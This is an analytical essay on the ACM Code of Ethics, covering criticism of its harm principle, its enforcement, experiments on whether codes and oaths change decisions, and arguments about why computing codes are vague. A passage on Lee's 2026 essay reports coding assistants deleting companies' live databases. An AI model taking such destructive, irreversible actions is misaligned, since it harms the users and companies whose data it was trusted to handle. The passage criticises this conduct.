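The second draft of principle 1.2 gave instructions only about unintentional harm. Some commenters thought the principle was inconsistent with military and police work, where a system may be intended to hurt people. The third draft therefore added that those responsible for intentional harm must ensure it is "ethically justified". According to a footnote in the annotated comparison, the ACM wanted to make clear that the code "does not prohibit working in the defense industry".

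In *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, Becker (2018) argued that this addition undermined the whole code. The main objection is that it lets people who plan a harm decide for themselves whether the harm is justified. Researchers need an ethics board's permission to expose volunteers to more than a minimal risk, but Principle 1.2 doesn't require a software team to ask anyone outside the team.

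Becker also objected that the third draft told professionals to minimise only unintended harm. Under that wording, a team designing a weapon to end a war would have no duty to choose a bomb that disables electronics over a hydrogen bomb. The final text requires professionals to minimise all harm. Becker had complained publicly about the draft but did not know what prompted the change. The principle still doesn't state that the good achieved must outweigh the harm, but this omission is less serious because few people would call a harm justified if it were out of proportion to its purpose.

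The code defines harm as negative consequences, but its examples are "unjustified" injury, "unjustified" damage and so on. Becker points out that someone who thinks an injury is justified can therefore deny that it is harm. The city could argue that any injury its fraud checks cause is justified, and so that the duty to minimise harm doesn't apply.

Becker's claim that the code fails by its own standards is less convincing. Under principle 2.3, professionals should challenge rules that have an inadequate moral basis or cause recognisable harm, and Becker thinks principle 1.2 is such a rule. But principle 1.2 allows intentional harm only where the harm is justified, so breaking it by causing unjustified harm would not make things better.

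The main objection is partly right. The code requires that the harm actually be justified, so a team that sincerely believes in a bad justification still breaks the rule. Principle 2.4 tells professionals to seek review by peers and stakeholders "whenever appropriate", and the preamble recommends that decision-making be accountable to everyone affected. But the team decides when review is appropriate, so the contractor and the city could agree between themselves that investigating 4,400 honest people was justified, without hearing from a single claimant. A sentence requiring independent review of any system meant to harm people would have closed this gap without defining harm or the public good.

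Becker took no position on whether the code should apply to military personnel, but objected that the ACM had accommodated the arms industry without openly discussing what it stood for, at a time when Google and Microsoft employees were protesting against government contracts. Gotterbarn welcomed such protests. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), he cited the Google employees who opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that might have used the company's AI to improve drone strikes, as a sign that professionals were thinking about their effect on society. The two positions are compatible because the code leaves individuals free to accept or refuse military work, which also means it gives little guidance to someone trying to decide.

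### A basis for decisions

In general, the drafters replied to their critics that the code was never meant to produce answers by itself. When ACM (2018) announced the new text, Gotterbarn described it as a basis for making ethical decisions, not "an algorithm for solving ethical problems." He also did not regard it as a complete list of duties, because new circumstances would create unforeseen problems.

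The same thinking explains the choice of verbs. By the drafters' count, the third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. They reasoned that if a professional must follow two principles and the situation allows only one, he or she will break the code either way. "Should" lets one principle yield to the other and gives the professional a chance to explain why. Such conflicts are a real difficulty, but a code could also handle them by writing exceptions into other firm duties, as Principle 2.3 does. It says that professionals must obey existing rules unless they have a compelling ethical justification not to.

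The booklet shows how the drafters expected people to use the code. It offers four steps, called CARE: consider who is affected, analyse how the code applies, review the possible actions and evaluate the decision. In one of its invented cases, a web hosting company keeps criminals' software online and ignores repeated requests to remove it. Security experts write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the software. According to the analysis, this intentional harm is consistent with the code because the services are clearly malicious and other approaches have failed. But the experts have to confine the worm to the company's systems and take precautions to protect innocent customers' data.

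A classroom exercise addresses the abuse that worried Becker. Pat is writing the guidance system for a bomb with an enormous blast and thinks accurate targeting is unnecessary because principle 1.2 allows intentional harm. Students must search the rest of the code for people and duties that Pat has overlooked.

In ACM's *Case Study* on automated weapons, principle 1.2 leads to a prohibition. A defence contractor adds facial recognition and then tear gas to its autonomous vehicles, and secretly agrees to develop lethal versions for several governments. The *Case Study* concludes that the harm is not ethically justified, partly because the weapons would hurt innocent people without due process. Several engineers resign and plan to speak out, and the company sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. The *Case Study* supports the engineers but also considers the lawsuit justified.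 It says they should accept the consequences, which is consistent with principle 2.3 but could leave them with legal bills.

These cases show that principle 1.2 can permit one harmful system and forbid another, for reasons others can examine. They also add conditions that the principle doesn't state, such as trying less harmful methods first. But the facts in each case strongly favor one answer, since one involves a criminal host and the other involves secret killing machines. The fraud score is a harder case because the city has a legitimate purpose and some of the harm falls on people it is trying to help.

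Gotterbarn's reply therefore answers only part of the criticism. Every code requires judgement, and anyone who wanted an algorithm was asking for too much. But a clause can leave room for judgement and still rule out some conduct, as the privacy principle does when it forbids using clinic records without consent. The complaint that other clauses rule out nothing has to be assessed clause by clause, and it is largely correct for principle 3.1.

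### What the ACM can do about a breach

In 2022, ACM's enforcement procedure applied only to members of the association and its special interest groups. A complaint had to identify the provision concerned and normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged breach. The chair of the ethics committee could reject it, offer the member a way to put things right, or start an inquiry. A member who disputed the outcome could have a hearing before the ACM's Council, where a finding against the member required a three-quarters vote of the whole Council. If the member agreed, a panel of three Council members could hear the case instead.

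The sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans from conferences and from the ACM's publications. Such bans could seriously damage an academic's career but might make no difference to a programmer at a bank. In 2022 the ACM's president decided appeals. An Appeals Committee now decides them, and its decisions are final.

The ACM rarely uses these powers. An ACM committee reported in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that the association received five to ten complaints under the code each year, and that two to five of these were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. The association also received about 100 complaints a year about its publications, about 35 of them actionable. Gotterbarn told Xconomy that the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but not many, and now preferred to talk to people about their decisions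 and help them repair any harm.

A claimant whom the city's score had wrongly flagged would get little from this procedure. They would have to find out who built the score, and at least one of the builders would have to be an ACM member. By then the 180-day limit might have passed, although the chair could waive it. The ACM could also decline the complaint if another institution, such as a court, had a greater interest in the matter. Even if the complaint succeeded, the ACM could punish the engineer but could not compensate the claimant or make the city stop using the score.

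The ACM keeps its proceedings as private as it reasonably can, though it may announce the result of a Council vote to its members. This is a further problem because the code relies on judgement, and professionals could learn a good deal from seeing how the ACM had judged real cases, but the cases they have are mostly fictional. The committee that published the figures proposed sharing more information about serious breaches, mainly to protect people from further harm. A law firm that reviewed the proposal warned of a significant risk of defamation claims against the ACM.

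Anyone who nominates a candidate for an ACM award must also attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate has not violated the code. In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, Vardi, a senior editor of the ACM's magazine, asked how this applies to the leaders of companies that make money by collecting personal data for targeted advertising. He thought it would be extremely difficult to argue that this business supports the public good. He also noted that Google funds the million-dollar prize that accompanies the Turing Award, the ACM's highest honour. The code's emphasis on the public good gave him grounds for the question, but it doesn't establish how much responsibility a leader bears for a company's business model.

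### Language models in 2026

The 2018 text was still in force in late 2026. ACM lists the code among its current policies, and the programmer Graham Lee quoted the 2018 wording as the current code in November 2026. In *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation*, Lee (2026) applied three of the code's principles to large language models and the companies that build them.

Principle 1.1 produced the least definite result. Lee found it unclear whether all the leading companies were contributing to society, and relied mainly on what their chief executives had said about jobs. Someone who expected the technology to create better jobs could cite the same principle in its favour. The result for Principle 1.5, on respecting creative work, was not much more definite, because Lee thought society had not agreed on how copyright should apply to digital works.

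Lee got further with principle 1.2, because its guidance gives examples of harm. One is "unjustified destruction of information", and Lee counted coding assistants' deletion of companies' live databases as a case of it. Lee thought the assistants' makers could foresee such deletions, even though people also destroy data by mistake, and that asking users in small print to check for errors was not a serious attempt to prevent them. Lee also thought critics had overstated the environmental damage. If companies were neglecting sustainability, Lee suggested requiring them to produce a plan, perhaps with a moratorium until they had one, rather than banning the technology. The code supports the concern about the environment, but the remedy was Lee's own.

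Lee invited readers to try the other parts of the code but did not discuss principle 2.5, the one that mentions machine learning. That principle would have supported a firmer answer about the databases. Under it, a company that cannot reliably predict when its coding assistant will destroy data has to keep reassessing that risk while customers use the assistant, or withdraw it.

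## From 2018: Evidence on whether a code changes what developers do

Lee went to the ACM code with a question already in mind, but in ordinary work a code can change a decision only if the developer knows about it, thinks of it at the time and gives it more weight than the deadline. Within months of the 2018 code's release, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill published the most direct test of whether this happens, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They showed the code to some developers and not to others, and found no significant difference in their decisions.

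### Eleven dilemmas

The participants were 63 students on a third-year software engineering course, who received extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States. The professionals had at least five years' experience, and most were over 40. Only 39 professionals and 24 students were familiar with the ACM and knew it had a code.

Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and they saw a short version of the code with the option to open the full text. All participants then answered 11 short dilemmas in random order, choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure.

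Most of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum, and the rest came from an earlier study of company codes. The researchers tested 21 of them on nine graduate students and favoured those the students disagreed about, reasoning that people don't need a code when the choice is obvious.

One vignette was based on an engineer at Waymo, the self-driving car company, who took its code home and soon left for a competitor. Participants could either download the data to a personal hard drive and keep developing at home, or stay at work longer. Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an emissions test. The table shows how many participants chose the more dubious option in each case.

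| | Students with the code | Students without | Professionals with the code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the data home** | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |
| **Build software that evades a test** | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |

The paper's results identify the second option only by a letter, but its other figures for the students show clearly which option it was.

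For each vignette, the researchers compared the two groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher than the other's. They corrected for false positives from running many tests. No difference was significant at the 5 per cent level, among either students or professionals. Excluding the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company description did not change the results.

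### How much the result rules out

The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and would probably have missed a code that changed the minds of one in ten developers. It had 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other. If a dilemma split the control group evenly, the code would have had to move about 26 in every 100 professionals to the other answer for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting its influence. For the students, the figure is about 33 in 100. Correcting for multiple tests raises both figures.

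In the vignette about collecting user data, 56 per cent of all participants with the code chose one particular answer, compared with 42 per cent of those without it. The difference was in the same direction for students and professionals. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one test in fifteen, so a set of eleven tests would contain at least one about half the time. The result is therefore no evidence that the code worked. But a larger study should test this vignette first, because the 2018 code is most definite about privacy.

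The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM's text with a general appeal to ethics. This is a good test of normative content, since people who learn something new from a text should change some of their answers. The code could change few answers on the Waymo vignette, because 84 per cent of the professionals chose to stay late whether or not they had seen it. The researchers also preferred dilemmas that divided people, which may have produced cases in which the code leaves the decision to the reader.

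However, vagueness is a poor explanation for the answers about evading a test, because the code calls for honesty and normally requires professionals to obey existing rules. Yet 43 per cent of the professionals who had received the code were willing to build the software, slightly more than in the control group. Perhaps they didn't connect the code with the case, or didn't feel bound by a code they had just encountered as background to a questionnaire.

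Reading a code once is a weak intervention. The ACM also intends its code for teaching, and a student who spends a term applying it to cases might respond differently. The study measured intentions rather than actual decisions, because people in the pilot interviews were uncomfortable discussing their own past decisions. If people describe themselves as more principled than they are, a code has less room to improve their questionnaire answers than their conduct at work.

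The questionnaire also left out the other people involved. Davis sees a code as a convention that works by changing what engineers expect of one another, but each participant answered alone, with no job at risk. McNamara and colleagues mention that Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers but never took their concerns to the authorities. The engineers already knew something was wrong, so a code would have had to help them act on it.

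Later accounts often overstate the result. NC State's press release was headlined *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), but the paper reports only that it found no evidence of an influence. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the experiment to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, cite it as though it had also covered the IEEE's code. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication by late 2026, so all these claims rest on one experiment with 168 participants.

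### Students who knew about Volkswagen

One comparison did produce a difference. After the questionnaire, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories, and 19 students and one professional mentioned Volkswagen. None of those 19 students had chosen to build the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if someone helped them see how their own choices resemble notorious cases.

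The idea is plausible and fits Lichtenberg's argument that a specific description makes self-deception harder. But the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew the story. Students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway, and a student who had just agreed to cheat had a reason not to mention Volkswagen. Anandayuvaraj (2022), in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, a short review of the paper, also notes that the sample was very small.

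### Having a code and enforcing it

Research on other occupations is older and more extensive, though its results are mixed. McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. But they list six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present.

In a 2010 meta-analysis, the management researchers Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño statistically combined more than thirty years of research on unethical choices in organisations. They treated the existence of a code and its enforcement as separate factors. Merely having a code made no detectable difference, but strong enforcement was associated with less unethical behaviour. *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the enforcement finding rests on a limited number of studies. A company that investigates breaches may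 also hire more carefully or have better managers, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

The meta-analysis also found, unexpectedly, that several factors predicted people's behaviour better than they predicted people's intentions. If the same is true of codes, questionnaires like McNamara's may understate how much a code changes behaviour.

Most of this evidence concerns company codes, which employers can enforce by dismissing people. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, a survey of 613 American management accountants, also covered professional codes. Accountants whose employers had a code perceived less wrongdoing at work but were no more inclined to report it. Professional codes made no difference to perceived wrongdoing or to the inclination to report it. The ACM rarely enforces its code, so this evidence suggests that its code has little effect on conduct,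 even if it is well written.

### Whether the wording matters

No experiment on a computing code has compared a vague clause with a definite one. The nearest evidence comes from honesty oaths. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 wordings on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task and reported their own income, which the researchers taxed at 35 per cent for the Red Cross, so participants could keep more by lying. The study measured compliance as the share of true income they reported.

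| Wording | Average compliance | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise of "honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| The same, adding that "misreporting is forbidden" | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Promise of honesty "when reporting my final income" | 89.7% | 18.5% |

The oath that named the exact act did best, nearly halving the tax lost. The appeal to public trust, which resembles the language of many professional codes, did hardly better than no oath. This is weaker evidence for specific rules than it may seem, because although ten wordings clearly beat no oath, none reliably beat the plain promise after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

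The researchers chose most of the wordings by vote from 98 suggestions, and their forecasts of which would work best had almost no relation to the results. A committee drafting a code is probably no better at predicting which sentence will affect its readers.

Oaths also worked slightly better when people took them just before reporting their income than at the start. Many developers who read a professional code at all will have read it years before the decision it was meant to guide.

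Across all the wordings, an oath raised compliance by about four percentage points. Detecting a shift of that size in a choice that divides developers evenly would require around 2,450 people in each group, roughly fifty times the number of professionals who read the ACM code. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* also found a small average benefit, but in one of its studies the oath increased dishonesty.

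Such games provide only limited evidence about codes. Everyone in the tax game knew what honesty required and was only tempted to ignore it. The analyst with an untested lending model may be unsure how unequal its errors can acceptably be, and a promise to be honest won't resolve that uncertainty.

### Dutch bankers and their oath

The Dutch banker's oath is closer to a professional code, because people swear it as part of their job and can face disciplinary proceedings for breaking it. Senior executives have had to take it since 2013, and the requirement later spread to staff who deal with clients. According to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016), researchers found that two thirds of the financial staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it.

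Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, found that the oath could affect real advice. They had professional auditors confront 201 financial advisers with a conflict between the bank's interests and the client's. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor referred directly to the oath. The law already required every adviser to take the oath, so the study measured the effect of reminding advisers of it, not the effect of taking it.

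That is encouraging for anyone who wants to cite a code at work, but data science offers fewer chances to do so. People whom a model rejects rarely meet its developer, so they can seldom bring up a code the way a bank's customer can bring up the oath. The reminder would have to come from a colleague or a manager, and a manager may prefer not to give one.

### Developers in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of developers have mostly examined their working conditions. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports a survey in which 14 of the 22 developers who prioritised market deadlines said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Those who prioritised quality reported significantly less interference. Only about a third of respondents always understood how their code would affect its users, which makes a duty to avoid harming those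 users hard to apply. The groups were small and described their own behaviour, but the results suggest that much of the difficulty would remain even with a clearer ethics code.

Teaching more theory may not help much either. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) describes earlier research in which students taking a computing ethics course learned several ethical theories, but few referred to them when making decisions. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) still calls it an open question whether software professionals have adopted the ACM's and IEEE's codes at all.

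### Maven and Dragonfly

Some developers have used the ACM code in a dispute with their employer. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Later that year, employees opposed Dragonfly, a censored search engine Google was developing for China. Gotterbarn and Kreps, in *Being a Data Professional*, report that several ACM members at Google cited the code while resisting both projects. Gotterbarn had led the rewriting of the code, and their source is a news article about Dragonfly, so this is weak evidence of how often people cited the code or how much it mattered.

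Still, it shows that people with something to lose found the code worth citing. The code gave them professional grounds for an objection that a manager might otherwise have dismissed as personal politics, which is what Davis thought a code should do.

Several of the thousands of people who protested against Google's Maven contract cited the ACM code, but that doesn't show that the code caused the protest. Someone who has already decided to object will naturally look for texts in support. Google said at the beginning of June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, three weeks before the ACM adopted its new code, so anyone who cited the code in force during the main protest was using the 1992 version. Neither version forbids military work. An engineer who wanted Google to keep the contract could also have quoted the duty to avoid harm, arguing that better image analysis would spare civilians.

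Gotterbarn and Kreps acknowledge they do not know whether codes inspired all the recent activism by technology workers. It would help to know whether ACM members at Google signed the petition more often than similar colleagues outside the association, or whether anyone changed sides after reading the code. The petition may have done much of what Davis expected of a code, since each engineer could see from its 4,000 signatures how many others were willing to object.

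### Functions that remain untested

Researchers have mainly tested whether a code or an oath influences one person who reads it before making a choice. For computing codes, they have ruled out only a large immediate effect on stated intentions. The oath experiments also show that a reminder can strengthen a duty people already accept, and research on companies gives some support to the idea that punishment deters misconduct. Computing societies punish so few people that deterrence would be hard to study in them.

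Researchers have paid much less attention to the slower functions of codes. Nobody seems to have followed developers for years to see whether learning a code changes how they describe their own work. Outsiders also use codes to judge professionals. Gotterbarn and Kreps mention that the ACM code came up in Oracle's lawsuit against Google over Java, and in a 2016 *New York Times* article about whether Apple's engineers might defy the government. A code can help outsiders judge professionals, and contribute to the profession's status, even if it never changes a developer's mind.

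The largest gap in the evidence concerns codes as conventions, and an experiment could help fill it. Researchers could pair developers and let either of them approve a dangerous release, with a penalty for refusing alone. In some pairs, both developers would read a rule against approving it and learn that their partner had read it too. In the other pairs, both would read the rule without knowing whether their partner had. If Davis is right, more people should refuse when they know their partner has read the rule. Repeating the experiment with a vague rule would also test the critics' complaint, because a developer can't count on a colleague to refuse something the rule doesn't clearly forbid.

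## 2019 and 2020: Why the codes are said to be vague

Critics say that ethics codes in computing seldom forbid anything clearly. Without a clear prohibition, a developer cannot count on colleagues to refuse a dangerous job. In 2019 and 2020, several scholars attributed this vagueness to the variety of people a code has to satisfy, the lack of an equivalent to a doctor's patient, and the power of employers. Fear of lawsuits and the pace of technological change may also contribute. Better drafting could overcome some of these obstacles, but not those that lie outside the text.

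### Two sentences from 1992

Luke Stark and Anna Lauren Hoffmann's article *Data Is the New What?* (2019) supplied much of the language for this criticism. It starts from popular metaphors. People call data the new oil, say it comes in floods, and talk of mining, banking and cleaning it, as Stark and Hoffmann explain in a short companion piece, *The language we use to describe data can also help us fix its problems*. The article proposes looking at the ethics of the professions these metaphors evoke, instead of drawing only on the norms of computer science, information science and statistics.

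A metaphor for data can suggest who has a claim on the professional. Money in a bank still belongs to the depositor, who can ask for it back. Oil belongs to whoever has the right to drill, and the people most likely to complain are neighbours whose water it pollutes. An analyst who thinks of hospital records as deposits will ask what the patients agreed to, while one who thinks of them as oil will look for a licence. The metaphors don't settle which analyst is right, but they raise the question of who has a claim, which the word "society" obscures.

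In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) reports that Stark and Hoffmann found that codes, especially in computing, rarely make explicit claims about normative principles or obligations to society. Green says the codes instead offer broad advice, such as professional computing societies' calls to contribute to society and human well-being and to be "ever aware" of the social, economic, cultural and political impacts of one's work.

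Only one of the two examples comes from a computing society. The advice about well-being is the first imperative of the ACM's 1992 code. The advice about awareness matches the Professional Guidelines that the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T) adopted in May 1992. Both examples are used in a debate about data science, but they were written before most people had heard of the web.

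The two examples are also among the most general sentences in their documents. A member of ASIS&T can be fully aware of a system's political impact and do nothing about it. But ASIS&T's guidelines also require members to dispose properly of data about users, tell employers about conflicts of interest, and make known any biases, errors and inaccuracies they find. An analyst who discovers that a dataset leaves out most rural patients would break that last rule by keeping quiet. Similarly, the guidance under ACM's imperative requires people who design systems to make others aware of any potential damage to the environment. The examples therefore show that the codes contain some empty sentences, but not that the codes as a whole are empty.

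Stark and Hoffmann also argued that codes increasingly "serve to demarcate data culture as a domain of experts". This extends the sociologists' account of professional identity to data, but the codes draw the boundary so loosely that anyone with an interest in the field can count as a member. The ACM's 2018 code addresses "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", and Data for Democracy wanted to hear from people who only consume data.

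The claim is more convincing if it is about who gets to define the problems. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark studied seven public statements on ethical AI, issued between December 2015 and May 2018 by organisations including OpenAI, the police equipment supplier Axon, and the Partnership on AI, a group formed by large technology companies. The researchers used frame analysis to identify which problems and solutions the statements presented as common sense and which they left out. One author coded the statements, and the other two reviewed the themes.

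The Partnership on AI listed engagement with experts separately from engagement with "other stakeholders", including users and companies disrupted by AI. Greene and colleagues summarise the difference as "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." These statements came from companies, researchers and campaigners, so they are only indirect evidence about professional codes.

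A group of experts can also be useful to outsiders. *Approaching Ethical Guidelines for Data Scientists* (2019) urges statisticians to help make data science a proper profession, because otherwise the field will fail to build public trust. This is compatible with Stark and Hoffmann's complaint, since people have much more reason to trust a body of experts that accepts definite duties in return for its standing than one that only promises to be aware of them.

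### Whom the codes serve

In *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, Washington and Kuo (2020) asked whether codes that promise to benefit society are meant to benefit everyone. They compared ten codes from associations, including the ACM, the IEEE and the Data Science Association, with five from Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and the data company Acxiom. Seven researchers read every code independently, and the team then checked its impressions by counting words. The only noun phrase common to all fifteen codes was "personal data".

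Washington and Kuo concluded that both companies and associations confuse consumers with society. Their counts support this much better for companies than for associations. The rates in the table are calculated from their totals.

| | Five company codes | Ten association codes |
|---|---|---|
| **Total words** | 20,250 | 23,521 |
| **"Consumer", "customer" and "client"** | 122 | 27 |
| **Rate per 1,000 words** | 6.0 | 1.1 |
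| **Words for people in general** | 1,560 | 1,791 |
| **Rate per 1,000 words** | 77 | 76 |

Companies and associations mentioned people about equally often, but companies mentioned customers five times as often as associations did. The Data Science Association used "client" more than any other organisation, which is unsurprising in a code modelled on lawyers' rules. Word counts are a crude guide to meaning, because a clause protecting people who are not clients still adds to the count for "client".

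Washington and Kuo used interviews with thirty community organisers and activists as well as the codes. One worked with Dalits, people at the bottom of the Indian caste system, who had met Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, to discuss their safety on the platform. Dorsey posed with their poster against "Brahminical patriarchy". After the photograph provoked a backlash, Twitter's head of legal affairs apologised to those it had offended and said the company had failed to be impartial. The organiser thought Twitter had sided with the people harassing them.

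The harassers and the activists were all Twitter users, so replacing "society" with "users" would not have helped anyone at the company decide what to do. A clause has to specify which users come first. Washington and Kuo recommend discussing vulnerable groups explicitly and moving a company's promises to its customers into a separate document, both of which a drafter could easily do.

Sometimes even the headings make it unclear whom a duty benefits. ASIS&T lists the duties to resist censorship and promote equal access to information under "Responsibility to Association". Knox (2016), in *Request to Review ASIS&T Professional Guidelines*, sent members a revised version of this list under the heading "Responsibility to Society".

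### What a list of values can rule out

Even a team that knows exactly whom it serves may not know what to do for them. In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the nature of values, which they call underdetermined. Nobody reasonable disputes that software should respect human dignity, for example, but no one can deduce from this how to build a particular feature. In one survey they cite, 73 of 84 documents on AI ethics mentioned transparency, but the documents differ in how they define such values and which they prioritize.

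Their main example is the conflict between privacy and transparency. If a product does badly on both, its developers can improve one without harming the other. Eventually they reach what economists call the efficiency frontier, where any gain in one means a loss in the other. Suppose a sports authority wants an app that tracks athletes to deter doping, and the developers have four designs. The scores out of ten are invented.

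| Design | Privacy | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Records location all day** | 1 | 9 |
| **Records location for one agreed hour a day** | 6 | 6 |
| **Does the same, and copies the athlete's contacts** | 3 | 6 |
| **Records location only at competitions** | 9 | 2 |

One design dominates another if it scores at least as high on both values and higher on at least one. The one-hour design dominates the version that also copies contacts, so a code that endorses both values rules that version out. None of the remaining three dominates another, and the code gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others. Gogoll and colleagues add that the best balance depends on the purpose. People might accept close tracking of professional athletes but be appalled if a navigation app tracked a family driving to the seaside as closely.

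A bare list of values therefore has a little normative content. An engineer who can show that a design is worse in one way and better in none has a strong argument against it. Such designs do occur, for example when companies collect data they have no good use for. Gogoll and colleagues understate the usefulness of codes when they call them "of little use" in cases where a team can improve on every value at once.

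They also predict that developers given such lists will pick whichever value justifies the cheapest option, become indifferent to the code, check for ethical problems only after building the product, and rely on gut feeling. These predictions are plausible, but the paper only argues for them and does not test them on developers.

Gogoll and colleagues conclude that codes "do not and cannot" replace deliberation. They want teams to identify the values at stake and ask questions such as whether they would accept a feature in all similar situations and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This resembles the guide Luegenbiehl proposed for engineers in 1983 and has the same weakness, since two conscientious teams could choose different designs. The argument about underdetermined values does not apply to rules. A clause limiting anti-doping apps to one hour of tracking a day, for example,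 would forbid the all-day design. The argument does establish that nobody can write one such limit for every kind of software.

Greene and colleagues found that the AI statements treated "better building" as the only ethical way forward. The one firm limit they found was the Partnership on AI's opposition to technology that would violate international conventions or human rights. The Toronto Declaration, which human rights organisations helped to draft, asked companies only to "consider" not deploying a system whose risks were too high. Axon's ethics board could not veto the company's plans. The ACM's 2018 code, adopted a month after the newest of these statements, is firmer, since it rules out deploying some unpredictable systems unless someone keeps reassessing their risks.

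Gogoll and colleagues would not expect a developer to settle such questions. In their example of a robot that cares for elderly people, society decides whether it wants such robots, managers decide whether to build one, and a project team decides what it should be able to do. Developers choose only how to implement its features, such as whether the robot needs to store video of its patients. A developer who suspects that someone overlooked a serious problem at an earlier stage has a duty to check.

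This is a fair description of how many companies work, and it explains why a code for developers may offer little guidance on whether a product should exist. But it would exclude the situation in which engineers have most needed a code. Before the Challenger launch, Robert Lund had to decide whether to approve the launch at all, when it was too late to improve the design.

### Ten groups and one sentence

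A general code has to address people who do very different work. A rule about tracking athletes, for example, would be irrelevant to someone who maintains payroll software. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the diversity of people and interests involved in AI "necessarily pushes the search for common values and norms" towards abstraction. Fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. People can sincerely hold incompatible views of what fairness requires, so they can all promise to be fair without agreeing on any specific action.

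If all ten groups on a committee must accept a specific clause, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the clause has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving. A vague clause that each group has a 99 per cent chance of accepting has about a 90 per cent chance. After a few rounds of consultation, a code written this way will consist mostly of vague clauses, even though every group accepted most of the specific ones.

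Much of the vagueness comes from requiring unanimity. If six groups out of ten were enough, the specific clause would pass more than 99 per cent of the time. A society could therefore get a more definite code by voting on clauses and publishing the objections. Members who lose the vote might leave, however, and they would give up little by doing so because the occupation does not require a licence.

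The evidence suggests that codes are vague more because their readers do different work than because they come from different cultures. Green notes that the 84 sets of AI principles came mainly from the United States and Britain, with none from Africa or South America, yet were highly abstract. The software engineers' code of 1999 had a multinational task force and readers in different countries, but it contained eighty clauses. Most of those readers wrote, tested or managed software. A society with a more varied membership could add a section for each kind of work, although the history of engineering codes shows that organisations may adopt the general part and skip the rest.

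### Doctors have patients

Mittelstadt's main explanation is that AI has no equivalent of the patient. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a legal fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first. AI developers work mostly for private companies, which have no general duty to put the public's interests before commercial ones. Mittelstadt argues that this makes ethical decisions competitive rather than cooperative.

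He adds that medicine, unlike AI, has a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* repeats much of this comparison and asks who a standard for AI could be imposed on, since its developers are not a regulated profession.

Medicine's principles are no more precise than computing's. The European Commission's expert group on AI chose respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, and Mittelstadt points out that such lists closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. But doctors seldom reason directly from those principles. They mostly follow hospital policies and precedent, while ethics committees and professional boards handle difficult cases.

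Many of medicine's more definite rules followed disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 responded to Nazi experiments on human beings. In the United States, abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to the Belmont Report of 1978. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients, but its present code contains detailed opinions on many treatments and technologies. Computing has had scandals too, but Mittelstadt thinks none has yet produced a comparable set of specific duties.

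A fiduciary duty does not remove vagueness by itself. Doctors disagree about what is in a patient's best interests, just as engineers disagree about the public good. But the duty does rank interests, putting the patient before the hospital's budget.

Data scientists could adopt the same ranking, but it might protect the wrong person, as the Data Science Association's duty to clients did. In medicine, the person who seeks the doctor's help is usually also the person a mistake would hurt. In the lending example, the bank commissions the model, but the model's errors hurt the applicants.

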